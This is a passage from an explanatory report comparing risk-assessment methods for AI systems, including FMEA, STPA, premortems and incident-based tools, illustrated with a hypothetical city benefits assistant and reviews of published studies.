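| Read the payslips | Takes a weekly wage for a monthly one | The award is too high, and the office later reclaims the money | The payslip doesn't state the period clearly | Caseworker compares the income with the payslip | 6 | 7 | 4 | 168 |
| Decide whether the household qualifies | Refuses a household that qualifies | The rent goes unpaid and the family may be evicted | The draft counts wages from a job that has ended | Caseworker checks the dates | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
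| Write the letter | Leaves out a step of the sum | The tenant phones to ask for an explanation | The calculation is long | Caseworker reads the letter | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

The team needs to agree on what the scores mean before assigning them. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which includes an FMEA of a simplified clinical process, defines occurrence scores by frequency, from under 0.01 percent of cases at the bottom of the scale to over 5 percent at the top. The office could use that range and double the frequency with each point. With 50,000 applications a year, a 1 would then mean about 5 cases, a 2 about 10, a 6 about 160 and a 7 about 320.

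### What is wrong with the risk priority number

The wrongful refusal and the unclear letter get the same risk priority number, because 9 × 2 × 5 and 3 × 6 × 5 both equal 90. If caseworkers missed half the errors of each kind, the office would wrongly refuse about 5 families a year and send about 80 unclear letters. Few people would call these equally bad, but a team that prioritized by this number would have no reason to deal with the refusals first.

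Multiplying the scores is a mistake because they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it's twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, call the calculation mathematically flawed for this reason. They also point out that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers, and that small changes to a score can have very uneven effects. If the office raised the severity of the unclear letter by one point, its number would rise by 30, while the same change to the wrongful refusal would add only 10.

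The car industry has largely moved away from the risk priority number. Its older practice already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its number, according to Quality Digest, and SAE International played down thresholds for the number in its 2009 standard. In 2019 the American and German industry bodies AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the number with an "action priority", as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. Teams look up the priority in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, they must improve the controls or write down why the existing ones are acceptable, according to Relyence's software manual *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*. SAE International added the method to its own standard in 2021.

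Hospitals still multiply ratings to rank possible failures. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at a Finnish children's hospital that used the resulting risk priority numbers throughout, though with shorter rating scales.

### Whether separate teams agree

Action priority breaks the tie between the refusal and the letter, but the team still has to judge the scores that go into it, and another team might judge them differently. Studies in hospitals give some idea of how much teams' scores differ.

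*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a British radiotherapy centre where a facilitator sent 34 failure modes to team members, who scored them individually. On 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection varied by more than 5 points. The team then met, settled the scores by consensus, dropped two failure modes and added four. The finished table alone would not show that the team had disagreed about half of the original failure modes.

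*Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* found much better agreement. Only 5 percent of risk priority numbers differed significantly between a group that had full training and discussed the failures together and a group that had only brief training. This is encouraging for offices that can't provide long training. But when few people give scores, even a large difference may not be statistically significant. Both groups also scored the same failure modes, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have thought of the same ones.

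Some disagreement is also justified. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, rankings varied between professions and between two institutions, but the differences between institutions often arose because they worked differently. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, one hospital's team listed 378 potential failures and another's listed 184, but the teams were studying different units, so the difference may also be justified.

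Teams can agree with each other and still be wrong, so Shebl and colleagues compared FMEA results with reported incidents. Two teams from English hospitals had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers then collected 22 relevant incidents staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common type of incident in the records, which neither team had listed.

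The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. This difference is harder to interpret because hospital staff don't report every incident, so the teams may have been closer to the truth. The missing doses are a clearer failure of foresight, since the reports were already in the hospitals' own database. The benefits office could likewise use its existing records, starting with last year's appeals. Shebl and colleagues still consider FMEA useful for helping a mixed group understand a process, but they advise hospitals not to rely on it alone when setting priorities.

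It is also unclear how much harm FMEA prevents. Färlin-Helin and colleagues note that studies usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report whether failures then became rarer.

A team analysing an AI system needs to look beyond the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that also covers failures in data, tools, human work and governance. If the system has several AI agents, the team adds communication failures between them and collective behaviour that no single agent would show. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), language models can save time by suggesting failure modes, causes and effects, but their scores are inconsistent and people have to check the results.

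### STPA in four steps

In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety depends on how people, machines and their surroundings interact, so analysts can't establish it by examining components one at a time. She and John Thomas later built System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on this idea. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps.

Analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss occurs when something a stakeholder values is damaged or disregarded, such as a tenant's home, a household's privacy or the city's money. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. For the benefits assistant, one hazard is that a refusal takes effect against a household that qualifies.

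They then draw a control diagram with a box for every controller, which is a person, team or machine that can constrain something else, and for everything under control. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. In the benefits office, the manager controls the caseworkers by setting a daily target, and a caseworker controls each decision by signing or correcting the draft. The documents on file and the results of appeals are feedback. Every controller also acts on a representation of the current situation, which can be wrong. Analysts call this a process model, or a mental model if the controller is human.

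The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. Analysts take every downward arrow and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For a caseworker handling a draft refusal, these might be:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | The caseworker sees that the household qualifies but doesn't correct the draft |
| The controller takes it when it is unsafe | The caseworker signs a refusal based on wages from a job that has ended |
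| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The caseworker signs a refusal while the applicant's payslip is still in the post room |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The caseworker stops checking the documents after the first page |

Finally, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen, and turn them into safety requirements. STPA has no counterpart to the risk priority number, because analysts don't estimate how likely each scenario is.

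### A refusal in which no part fails

Hazard analysis can find harms that an FMEA would miss. Suppose an assistant drafts a decision on each application the day it comes in. Files used to wait months for a caseworker, which gave late documents time to reach them. Now an applicant forgets a payslip and posts it the next morning, and the post room has ten working days to scan it. On the third day, the caseworker opens a draft refusal that cites the missing payslip, finds no payslip in the file, and signs the refusal.

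An FMEA team that went through this case function by function would find nothing to put in the failure column:

- The post room is within its target.
- The assistant read the file correctly and applied the rule.
- The caseworker checked the draft properly.
- The letter gives the true reason.

A household has still lost a benefit it qualifies for, and neither a more accurate model nor a more careful caseworker would have prevented it. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) argues more generally that FMEA works from the bottom up and can't detect complex ethical failures at the level of the whole system.

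In STPA, the analyst would record the unsafe action in five parts. The controller is the caseworker, the action is signing a refusal, and the type is "too early". The context is that a relevant document has arrived but nobody has scanned it. The last part is a link to the hazard of refusing a household that qualifies. Several loss scenarios could explain the early refusal. The case file might not show that post is waiting, so the caseworker believes the file is complete. The caseworker might still assume, from the days of the backlog, that anything the applicant sent has reached the file by now. Or the manager might count decisions per day, so nobody wants to leave a draft unsigned. The office could hold every refusal based on missing documents until the post room has scanned that fortnight's letters.

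An FMEA could still catch a timing problem if someone from the post room raised it at a meeting, or if the team defined "decide at the right time" as a function. But the team would have to think of this itself, whereas STPA requires the analyst to consider timing for every control action.

### Early trials on AI

In 2022 few people who worked on the ethics of AI products had experience of FMEA or STPA. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners who assessed or managed social and ethical risks at six companies. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then ten minutes discussing it.

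The practitioners liked having a structure. Many thought an FMEA would need a separate study of the social setting, because its steps didn't prompt them to consider how people and the system interact. They liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and what those stakeholders could lose, but found it less familiar and wanted concrete evidence that it worked before they tried it. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions, so they are better evidence about whether companies would adopt the methods than about whether the methods find hazards.

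The 2023 study, *Beyond the ML Model*, put both to use on a text-to-image system, which generates pictures from written descriptions. The researchers interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems and held workshops with 15 artists. Rismani then led an FMEA and an STPA of each of three stages:

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
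| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |

Both totals are 47, but they count different things, so they can't show which method is better. Both analyses found that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data also removes new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. The system might then be unable to draw what artists from those groups describe. Only the STPA found problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to use them.

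One would expect this from the two procedures, though the same person led both analyses and could have carried ideas from one to the other. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting STPA earlier in development, because interactions between teams are often harder to change than single components. People who know each step well can then do its FMEA. For the benefits office, this would mean settling who checks what, and when, before anyone scores misread payslips.

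### PHASE and its three case studies

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon turned this experience into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for using STPA on AI. They developed it through three case studies and tried early versions with graduate students and in workshops.

A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model to warn doctors that a premature baby may have sepsis before they suspect it. The model is a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning, and the analysis describes it as running in the background without doctors acting on its output. Rismani worked mainly from a published paper and conversations with two of the people involved, and found 9 unsafe control actions in data collection, 12 in model development and 12 in clinical use. One hazard was that the training data might include measurements taken only because a doctor already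 suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to detect the doctor's suspicion, and so give no earlier warning. The control diagram also depended on hospital policy. An alarm is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, but if they have to act on it, the model in effect controls them.

Researchers in Canada are working on an artificial pancreas that sets insulin doses using reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns from rewards. Rismani met regularly for several months with two specialists, one of whom developed such algorithms for insulin. In the diagram of the working device, the patient controls nothing and cannot directly send feedback to the pump or the agent. Rismani found 17 unsafe control actions in this diagram, such as a glucose monitor sending false readings that lead the agent to set the wrong dose. All 17 were technical, and none directly concerned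 social or ethical risks. Those risks appeared when the analysis moved back to the design stage. For example, developers might train the agent in a simulation that leaves out some groups of patients, and the agent would then dose those patients badly.

The text-to-image case drew on the interviews and workshops from the earlier comparison and added loss scenarios to explain the unsafe actions. For example, the product team never sees the results of the filter that screens finished images, so it can't tell when its model and the filter conflict.

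Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps carried over to AI, but that certain traits of AI systems forced changes:

| Trait | Change in PHASE |
|---|---|
| Developers can't see or directly control much of what a model learns | Analysts draw the system's boundary around data collection, development and use, and not around the model |
| An AI system can take over decisions from people | The same system may be a controller in one diagram and under control in another |
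| Outputs are varied, and people dispute which of them are harmful | Losses include privacy, creativity and diversity as well as death, injury and poor performance |
| Retraining, updates and new uses change what a system can do | Analysts add loss scenarios in which these changes outpace the safeguards |

These traits affected the analysis to different degrees. Because the insulin agent was autonomous, there was a clear controller to examine. The image model was opaque, so the analysis focused more on the people who build it and use its pictures. The search for unsafe control actions needed the least change, although whether an AI system's action is unsafe often depends on the social setting.

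Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards against published research and with experts, so the hazards are plausible. But nobody has compared the lists with harms that later occurred, and two of the three systems were still in research. They also argue that an audit of the sepsis model alone could find nothing wrong and still miss a misdiagnosis by a doctor who trusts the alarm too much. The argument is sound, since such an audit doesn't include the doctor, but they didn't test it. Separate teams didn't analyse the same system either, so the case studies don't show whether STPA gives more consistent results than FMEA.

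### Time, disputed harms and models without a fixed use

Both methods take time. In the text-to-image study, each analysis of one stage took ten to twelve hours, on top of the interviews and workshops. An STPA of three stages of the benefits assistant could therefore take an analyst about a week. Hospital FMEAs can be shorter. The Finnish teams met for only two to four hours per analysis, and across eight analyses they found 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. But staff had proposed 19 topics and dropped seven because the participants had no time. Practitioners at technology companies told Rismani and colleagues that product teams earn credit for launches, which a risk assessment may delay.

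Defenders reply that the analysis saves money, because changing a design early is cheaper than changing a finished system. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) makes this argument for safety engineering and recommends STPA for AI systems that interact with operators. The argument is strongest when the organisation that pays for the analysis would also pay for the accident. A supplier of benefits software may never bear the cost of an eviction, so the city would have to require the analysis in the contract.

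Disagreement about what counts as harm is a deeper problem. Everyone agrees that a plane shouldn't crash, but the practitioners in the 2022 interviews didn't agree on what they were trying to prevent. Some defined social and ethical risks as harms to users or society, some as breaches of their company's AI principles and some as violations of human rights. The choice of definition affects the whole analysis. If the city's finance director writes the list of losses, it may include only overpayments and fraud, in which case the refusal sent before the payslip was scanned will not appear as a hazard.

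Rismani, Dobbe and Moon accept that their guideline can't make anyone's list of losses complete. They require analysts to write the losses down first, so that other people can see what is missing and object. They also recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their results. Writing the list down helps only if tenants or their advisers get to see it. Some objections also can't be listed as losses. The 2022 paper gives the example of software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make the software slightly safer, but neither addresses the objection that no one should automate the task.

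STPA also requires analysts to describe human relationships in terms of control and feedback. Two caseworkers who discuss a difficult claim at lunch influence each other, but neither controls the other, so a diagram may omit their conversation. One ethicist in the interviews therefore wanted experts who understand these limits to take part in the analysis.

General-purpose models are hard to analyse from the start, because a team can't list the functions of a system that people might use for almost anything. Several practitioners raised this problem about language models and image generators. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon address it by limiting the analysis to one use. "Use of the image generator" is too vague to analyse, but a film-maker producing a storyboard for a client is specific enough, because someone chooses the prompts, sets the filters and decides what to publish. The earlier comparison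 also found dozens of failures and hazards by examining the work around the model, without any details of the model itself.

This works well for the benefits office, which has one use to analyse, but less well for the company that supplies the underlying model, which would need a new analysis for each use and doesn't know them all. The company can still analyse what it controls, such as how it prepares data, sets filters and passes safety requirements between teams. The city could then ask its supplier for that analysis and add its own, with the post room in the diagram.

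## Imagining failures with premortems, past incidents and language models

FMEA and STPA both take a team through a system piece by piece. In a premortem, the team instead assumes that the project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein recommended the exercise to managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) because too many people keep their doubts to themselves while a plan can still be changed.

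### A premortem on the benefits assistant

Klein's version has five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

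Klein especially wants the reasons people would normally leave out for fear of seeming undiplomatic. In a premortem at one very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired.

Suppose the benefits office tries this a month before launch. The project manager tells four colleagues that a year has passed, the city has switched the assistant off, and the council has apologised to tenants. The first round might go like this:

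| Who | Why the assistant failed | What the office could change |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager | The supplier updated its model in the summer, and nobody tested the new version on housing claims | Require notice of updates and rerun the tests each time |
| Caseworker | Correcting a draft meant filling in a form, while signing it took one click | Drop the form |
| Rules officer | Benefit rates rose in April, and the assistant used the old ones for three weeks | Check sample drafts by hand whenever rates change |
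| Tenant adviser | People paid in cash had no payslips to upload and gave up | Accept other proof, and count unfinished applications |
| Finance officer | The director who wanted the assistant left, and her successor cut the staff who checked it | Fund the checks for as long as the assistant runs |

At 50,000 applications a year, using old rates for three weeks would affect about 2,900 drafts. An FMEA would probably have found that problem, since applying the rules is one of the assistant's functions, but it has no row for a director's resignation. The premortem missed the payslip waiting in the post room, because nobody who works there came to the meeting and the method includes no step for checking there.

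### Why assume that failure is certain?

When a leader asks what could go wrong, people have to think of a cause and then decide whether it is likely enough to mention. If the leader instead asks them to assume the plan has failed and explain why, they can skip the second step. They also don't have to volunteer criticism in front of the plan's author, because the leader has asked everyone for reasons.

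Klein describes a team preparing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. One member, who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting, said in the premortem that one of the algorithms wouldn't fit easily on some of the laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours to run when people needed quick results. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The story shows that a premortem can bring out information like this, but Klein chose it as an example, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

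An ordinary invitation to comment can fail to draw out concerns, even among people who study decisions. McDermott (2023) attended a class on premortems that Klein gave at a 2022 conference. Klein let the audience read the workshop agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

The method also uses hindsight bias by asking a team to treat the failure as known. But this may make failure feel more likely than it is. The office would do better to collect reasons for failure in the premortem and estimate their probabilities on another day, using appeal records and test results.

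The number of reasons a leader asks for might also matter. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before a real exam or just after learning their grades. Biases such as shifts in confidence depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. A team asked for 12 reasons a plan could fail may decide the plan is sound because the last few reasons were so hard to find.

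### The 30 percent claim

In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein credits this study for his claim that people become 30 percent better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" when they imagine the outcome has already happened. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this is not what the study measured. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their study does not support the word "correctly".

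If an ordinary discussion of the benefits assistant produces 10 reasons for failure, 4 of which later prove right, and a premortem produces the same 10 plus three more, the premortem's benefit depends on whether the extra reasons are right. If all three are wrong, the office has more to investigate but has foreseen no additional problems. If all three are right, it has foreseen 7 problems instead of 4, a 75 percent improvement. The 1989 result is compatible with both outcomes.

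The claim has also lost its condition as people repeated it. A City University of New York textbook attributes the 30 percent to "the simple exercise of imagining what could go wrong", which is close to the ordinary question that the comparison group considered.

A 2016 experiment compared the quality of the risks found through brainstorming and premortems. Collins reports that Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two methods. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes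 to the plan.

The plan came from a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against problems that had surprised its planners. The premortem teams named more of these problems. This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, though it comes from roughly twenty teams and one torpedo project.

### Confidence, blame and errors

Most other experiments have measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned them to five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

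Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with 53 students and a smaller plan, in which a university responds to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate one.

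Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Nobody carried out the students' lockdown plan, so there is no way to tell whether their doubts were justified. Planners tend to be overconfident, so a drop in confidence is more likely to be a correction than a mistake, but a premortem might lower a team's confidence in a good plan as much as in a bad one.

*Premortem light*, a field study of 52 army cadets, came closer to measuring results. Each team of cadets did six timed exercises, using a shortened premortem for half of them and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. Differences in skill between teams can't explain these results, because each team used both methods. But the cadets found out almost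 immediately whether a plan had worked, while a benefits office might wait months for its first appeals.

It is less clear that premortems work better than every other way of imagining failure. When 72 people from university organisations checked their own group's plan for an engineering task, those who did a premortem gave about as many solutions and reasons for failure as those who imagined the worst case. In another experiment, 82 people checked an unfamiliar plan, and the premortem did produce more reasons.

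*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but also led people to blame more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. In three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, while others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told which kind, or imagined nothing. The drop in overconfidence was clearest in comparison with imagining success. People who did a premortem were no more likely to take action to improve their results.

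A project team might behave differently, because bad luck is a fair explanation for a wrong basketball prediction and these people were working alone on their own goals. But staff at the benefits office could still settle on "the supplier let us down", a comfortable reason for failure that leaves the project manager with nothing to do. The last column of the office's table is meant to guard against this by listing what the office itself could change about each reason. No one seems to have tested whether such a column works.

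A frank list of failures can also embarrass the people who wrote it. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), discussing premortems in the US government, warn that news of one may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan. They have therefore run theirs quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. But without a record, nobody can later check which failures the group foresaw. A city office could compromise by recording the date and the reasons given for failure, but not who gave each reason.

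### Starting from failures that have already happened

A premortem draws on what its participants know, and few caseworkers have seen an AI system fail. Several research tools try to make up for this lack of experience with recorded incidents or with possible harms suggested by a language model. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes three earlier tools and presents a new one.

AHA!, from 2023, takes a description of where an organisation will use an AI system and generates short stories, each combining an affected group with a way the system might misbehave. Crowd workers and a language model then describe what harm could follow. Its developers tried it on five proposed uses and interviewed nine responsible AI professionals. People and the model together gave more varied examples of harm than either did alone.

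BLIP, a system from 2024, uses a language model to extract and sort the undesirable consequences of technology reported in online articles. Fifteen computer science researchers listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with BLIP than from memory or by searching the web.

Farsight, also from 2024, is a tool that people use while writing the instructions for an AI application. It looks for incident reports whose text resembles those instructions and generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. That is encouraging, because a tool that only supplied answers might have made participants worse at this.

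The tests of these tools measured which harms people could name. They didn't follow any product to see which harms occurred.

### ECHO

*ECHO* looks for harms caused by five kinds of bias, including representation bias, in which the training data leave out part of the population, and deployment bias, in which people use a system in a setting it wasn't designed for. The user supplies a field of application, the list of biases and a list of possible harms. GPT-4 then proposes the people and organisations affected and writes a short scenario for each combination. For the benefits assistant, one scenario might read: "You are a self-employed cleaner. The assistant learned from decisions about people with regular salaries."

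Annotators read the scenarios and choose up to two harms for each from a fixed list. The results go into a grid with a row for each affected party and a column for each bias. A harm is included if at least half of the annotators chose it. If no harm reached half, the most frequently chosen one is included.

The trial covered medical diagnosis and hiring, with four affected parties in each. The annotators were GPT-4 and 251 students who had attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. When a diagnostic model was too simple to fit its data, 80 percent of annotators expected damage to the patient's health and well-being. When a company had checked its hiring system on unrepresentative data, 72 percent expected applicants to lose opportunities.

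These answers are sensible, but there is little evidence that the grid serves its purpose of connecting particular biases with particular harms. The choice of harms differed between biases at the usual 5 percent significance level in only one of the eight cases, patient groups. Four more met the looser 10 percent level that *ECHO* adopts for exploration. Annotators mostly expected sick people to suffer worse health and job applicants to lose jobs, whatever the bias. Each scenario had only about 16 responses, so the study may have missed real differences.

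ECHO is also limited by its fixed list of harms, which left out harms to society as a whole because these are difficult to trace to one design decision. An annotator who thought of a harm that wasn't on the list had no category for it. ECHO is therefore better suited to sorting known kinds of harm than to discovering new ones.

### RiskLens

RiskLens searches 2,034 recorded AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product. The user describes the product, and GPT-4o classifies it by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of application and the scale of operation. A ranking model then gives each incident a score:

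score = σ(1.18 × technology + 1.06 × field + 0.94 × scale + … + 0.50 × text similarity + b)

Each feature counts as 1 if the product and the incident match and 0 if they don't. The text term measures how alike the two descriptions are, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model adds a scenario of how something similar could happen to the product and suggests remedies. The user can adjust ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency.

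Tang and colleagues compared the ranking with a simpler method that uses only text similarity. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens returned a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method returned one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge. Over 246 such comparisons, GPT-4o chose the RiskLens incident 86.2 percent of the time. The figure was 85.3 percent for products that appeared in the following twenty months.

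However, GPT-4o had also produced the 50,000 relevance ratings used to train the ranking model, which gave that model an obvious advantage with GPT-4o as the judge. As a check, one researcher judged 50 of the pairs and another verified those judgements, which matched GPT-4o's on 86 percent of the pairs. This makes it unlikely that the preference is just a quirk of GPT-4o, but outside judges would have been more convincing.

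Twenty-one people familiar with AI also tried RiskLens. They drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used the tool, and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, so the improvement might have come from spending more time on the problem. Their comments led Tang and colleagues to add 13 features, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. The expanded model won 91.4 percent of its comparisons, but these used new criteria drawn from the same comments, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

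After finding an incident, a team still has to decide whether the same thing could happen to its own system. Tang and colleagues suggest asking what made the failure possible, whether those conditions exist in the new product, and what would prevent a repeat. The benefits office could try this with the Dutch childcare scandal. The Dutch model counted foreign nationality towards a risk score, which the benefits assistant doesn't do. But if the assistant learns from ten years of old decisions, and caseworkers used to demand more documents from foreign tenants, it could learn to do the same. The office could check its data for this pattern.

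Incident collections also miss some failures, because people can only record incidents they know about. For example, a tenant who gives up after failing to upload a payslip probably won't make the news the way a wrongful arrest does.

### Teams with and without AI

The tools described so far were mostly made for one person to use alone, while impact assessments usually involve a team. Govers and colleagues therefore tested AI help in group workshops. They compared free-form brainstorming with two structured methods, empathy mapping and the futures wheel, which traces chains of consequences from a single change.

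In empathy mapping, a team chooses a person whom the system affects and fills in what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues had each team do this for two people, one they could easily relate to and one they couldn't. The team then marked each entry as positive, negative or neutral, added related benefits and risks, sorted them into groups and proposed remedies. For the benefits assistant, the second person might be a night cleaner with two employers. Under "hears", someone might write that a neighbour told her any correction sends a claim to the back of the queue. This suggests that tenants may notice a mistake in a letter and not report it, a risk that neither the FMEA nor the premortem revealed.

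In early workshops, before the main test, participants asked for an AI tool that would contribute ideas like another team member. They then tried one that posted ideas on the shared board every few minutes and found it intrusive. One participant called it "patronising". The final version, based on GPT-4.1, contributed only when asked. It could give a hint, suggest or refine an idea, sort the notes into groups, and look up related incidents.

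Ten workshops with 54 people then tested this version. Six teams considered a companion chatbot for emotional support, one with and one without AI for each of the three methods. Four teams considered a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants, using only the structured methods. The teams recorded these numbers of ideas:

| | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidney system, no AI | Kidney system, with AI |
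|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Remedies | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI produced 48 percent more ideas. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report a 22 percent increase, but by their own counts it was 41 percent. The 22 percent figure fits the increase in benefits alone.

The totals overstate the AI's value for foreseeing harm, because most of the extra ideas were not risks. Of the 79 extra ideas about the chatbot, 39 were benefits and only 16 were risks. Of the 40 extra ideas about the kidney system, 30 were remedies and 4 were risks. Teams with AI listed 20 percent more risks for the chatbot and about 10 percent more for the kidney system. Extra remedies are also valuable if they work, but they serve a different purpose from foreseeing harm.

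Ninety people who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI regularly rated the ideas, with five scoring each one. For the chatbot, ideas from the teams with AI scored higher on most measures, including plausibility, probability and ease of use, though not on creativity overall. The average plausibility of a risk rose from 3.56 to 3.86 out of 5. For the kidney system, the only gains were that risks were more specific to the system and remedies looked more effective. Most people can imagine growing too attached to a chatbot, but few know how hospitals allocate kidneys, and Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough about the subject to build on its suggestions.

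Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Teams mostly turned to it when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant said that under time pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said". Govers and colleagues also noticed that human ideas more often concerned whole systems and long periods, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. They based this on reading the ideas and didn't measure it. If it holds more widely, a team that has a language model do the first round may overlook the same risks that a technical test would miss.

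They conclude that the structured methods clearly beat free-form brainstorming, but for risks only empathy mapping did. Its chatbot risks averaged 4.03 for plausibility, against 3.72 for free-form brainstorming. Risks from the futures wheel scored 3.69 for direct effects and 3.32 for the most remote. Remote effects naturally sound less plausible, so their low score isn't necessarily due to a fault in the method.

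All these comparisons rest on just ten teams, one for each combination of method, system and AI help, so a single talkative or well-informed member could account for much of any difference. The hundreds of rated ideas make the statistics look more reliable than they can be with so few teams.

### When an assessment makes people less anxious

After the chatbot workshops, people who had used AI felt less anxious about being responsible for the system than those who hadn't (1.77 versus 2.47 on a five-point scale). They were also more confident that they could carry out a risk assessment, and more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 versus 1.97). The kidney workshops showed no significant differences of this kind.

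Premortems seem to have the opposite effect, although the studies asked different questions. Veinott's students rated their confidence in a plan, while the workshop participants rated their own ability to assess risks. The figures on anxiety and recommendation are closer to a judgement of the product, and they became more favourable to it.

Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it would be if people had been more frightened than the risks warranted or too anxious to think about them. One participant said the risks no longer seemed "unmanageable or insurmountable", and someone who feels that way may be readier to work on them. But the workshop did not make the chatbot any safer, because nobody had built any of the remedies. Another participant felt more confident because "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks", but those developers were the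 workshop participants themselves, playing a role.

The long list of benefits and the remedies may both have contributed to the change of mood. Veinott's students also regained confidence after writing down solutions that nobody had carried out. A manager who wants a product approved could exploit this effect without meaning to, by ending every assessment with an hour on remedies and then asking the team how it feels. The benefits office could instead delay the launch vote until someone has shown that the remedies work on real applications.

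The workshops also don't show whether the teams were right about the risks. Raters judged how plausible and probable each risk seemed, but nobody checked which harms occurred. Such ratings favour familiar risks, so a team that had predicted ChatGPT would start filling its answers with references to goblins would have scored badly for plausibility. A better test, modelled on the torpedo experiment, would give teams the original plan for a real AI system and count how many of its later failures they name. For teams with AI help, the system would have to be recent enough that the language model hadn't been trained on accounts of its failures.

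## Second-order effects

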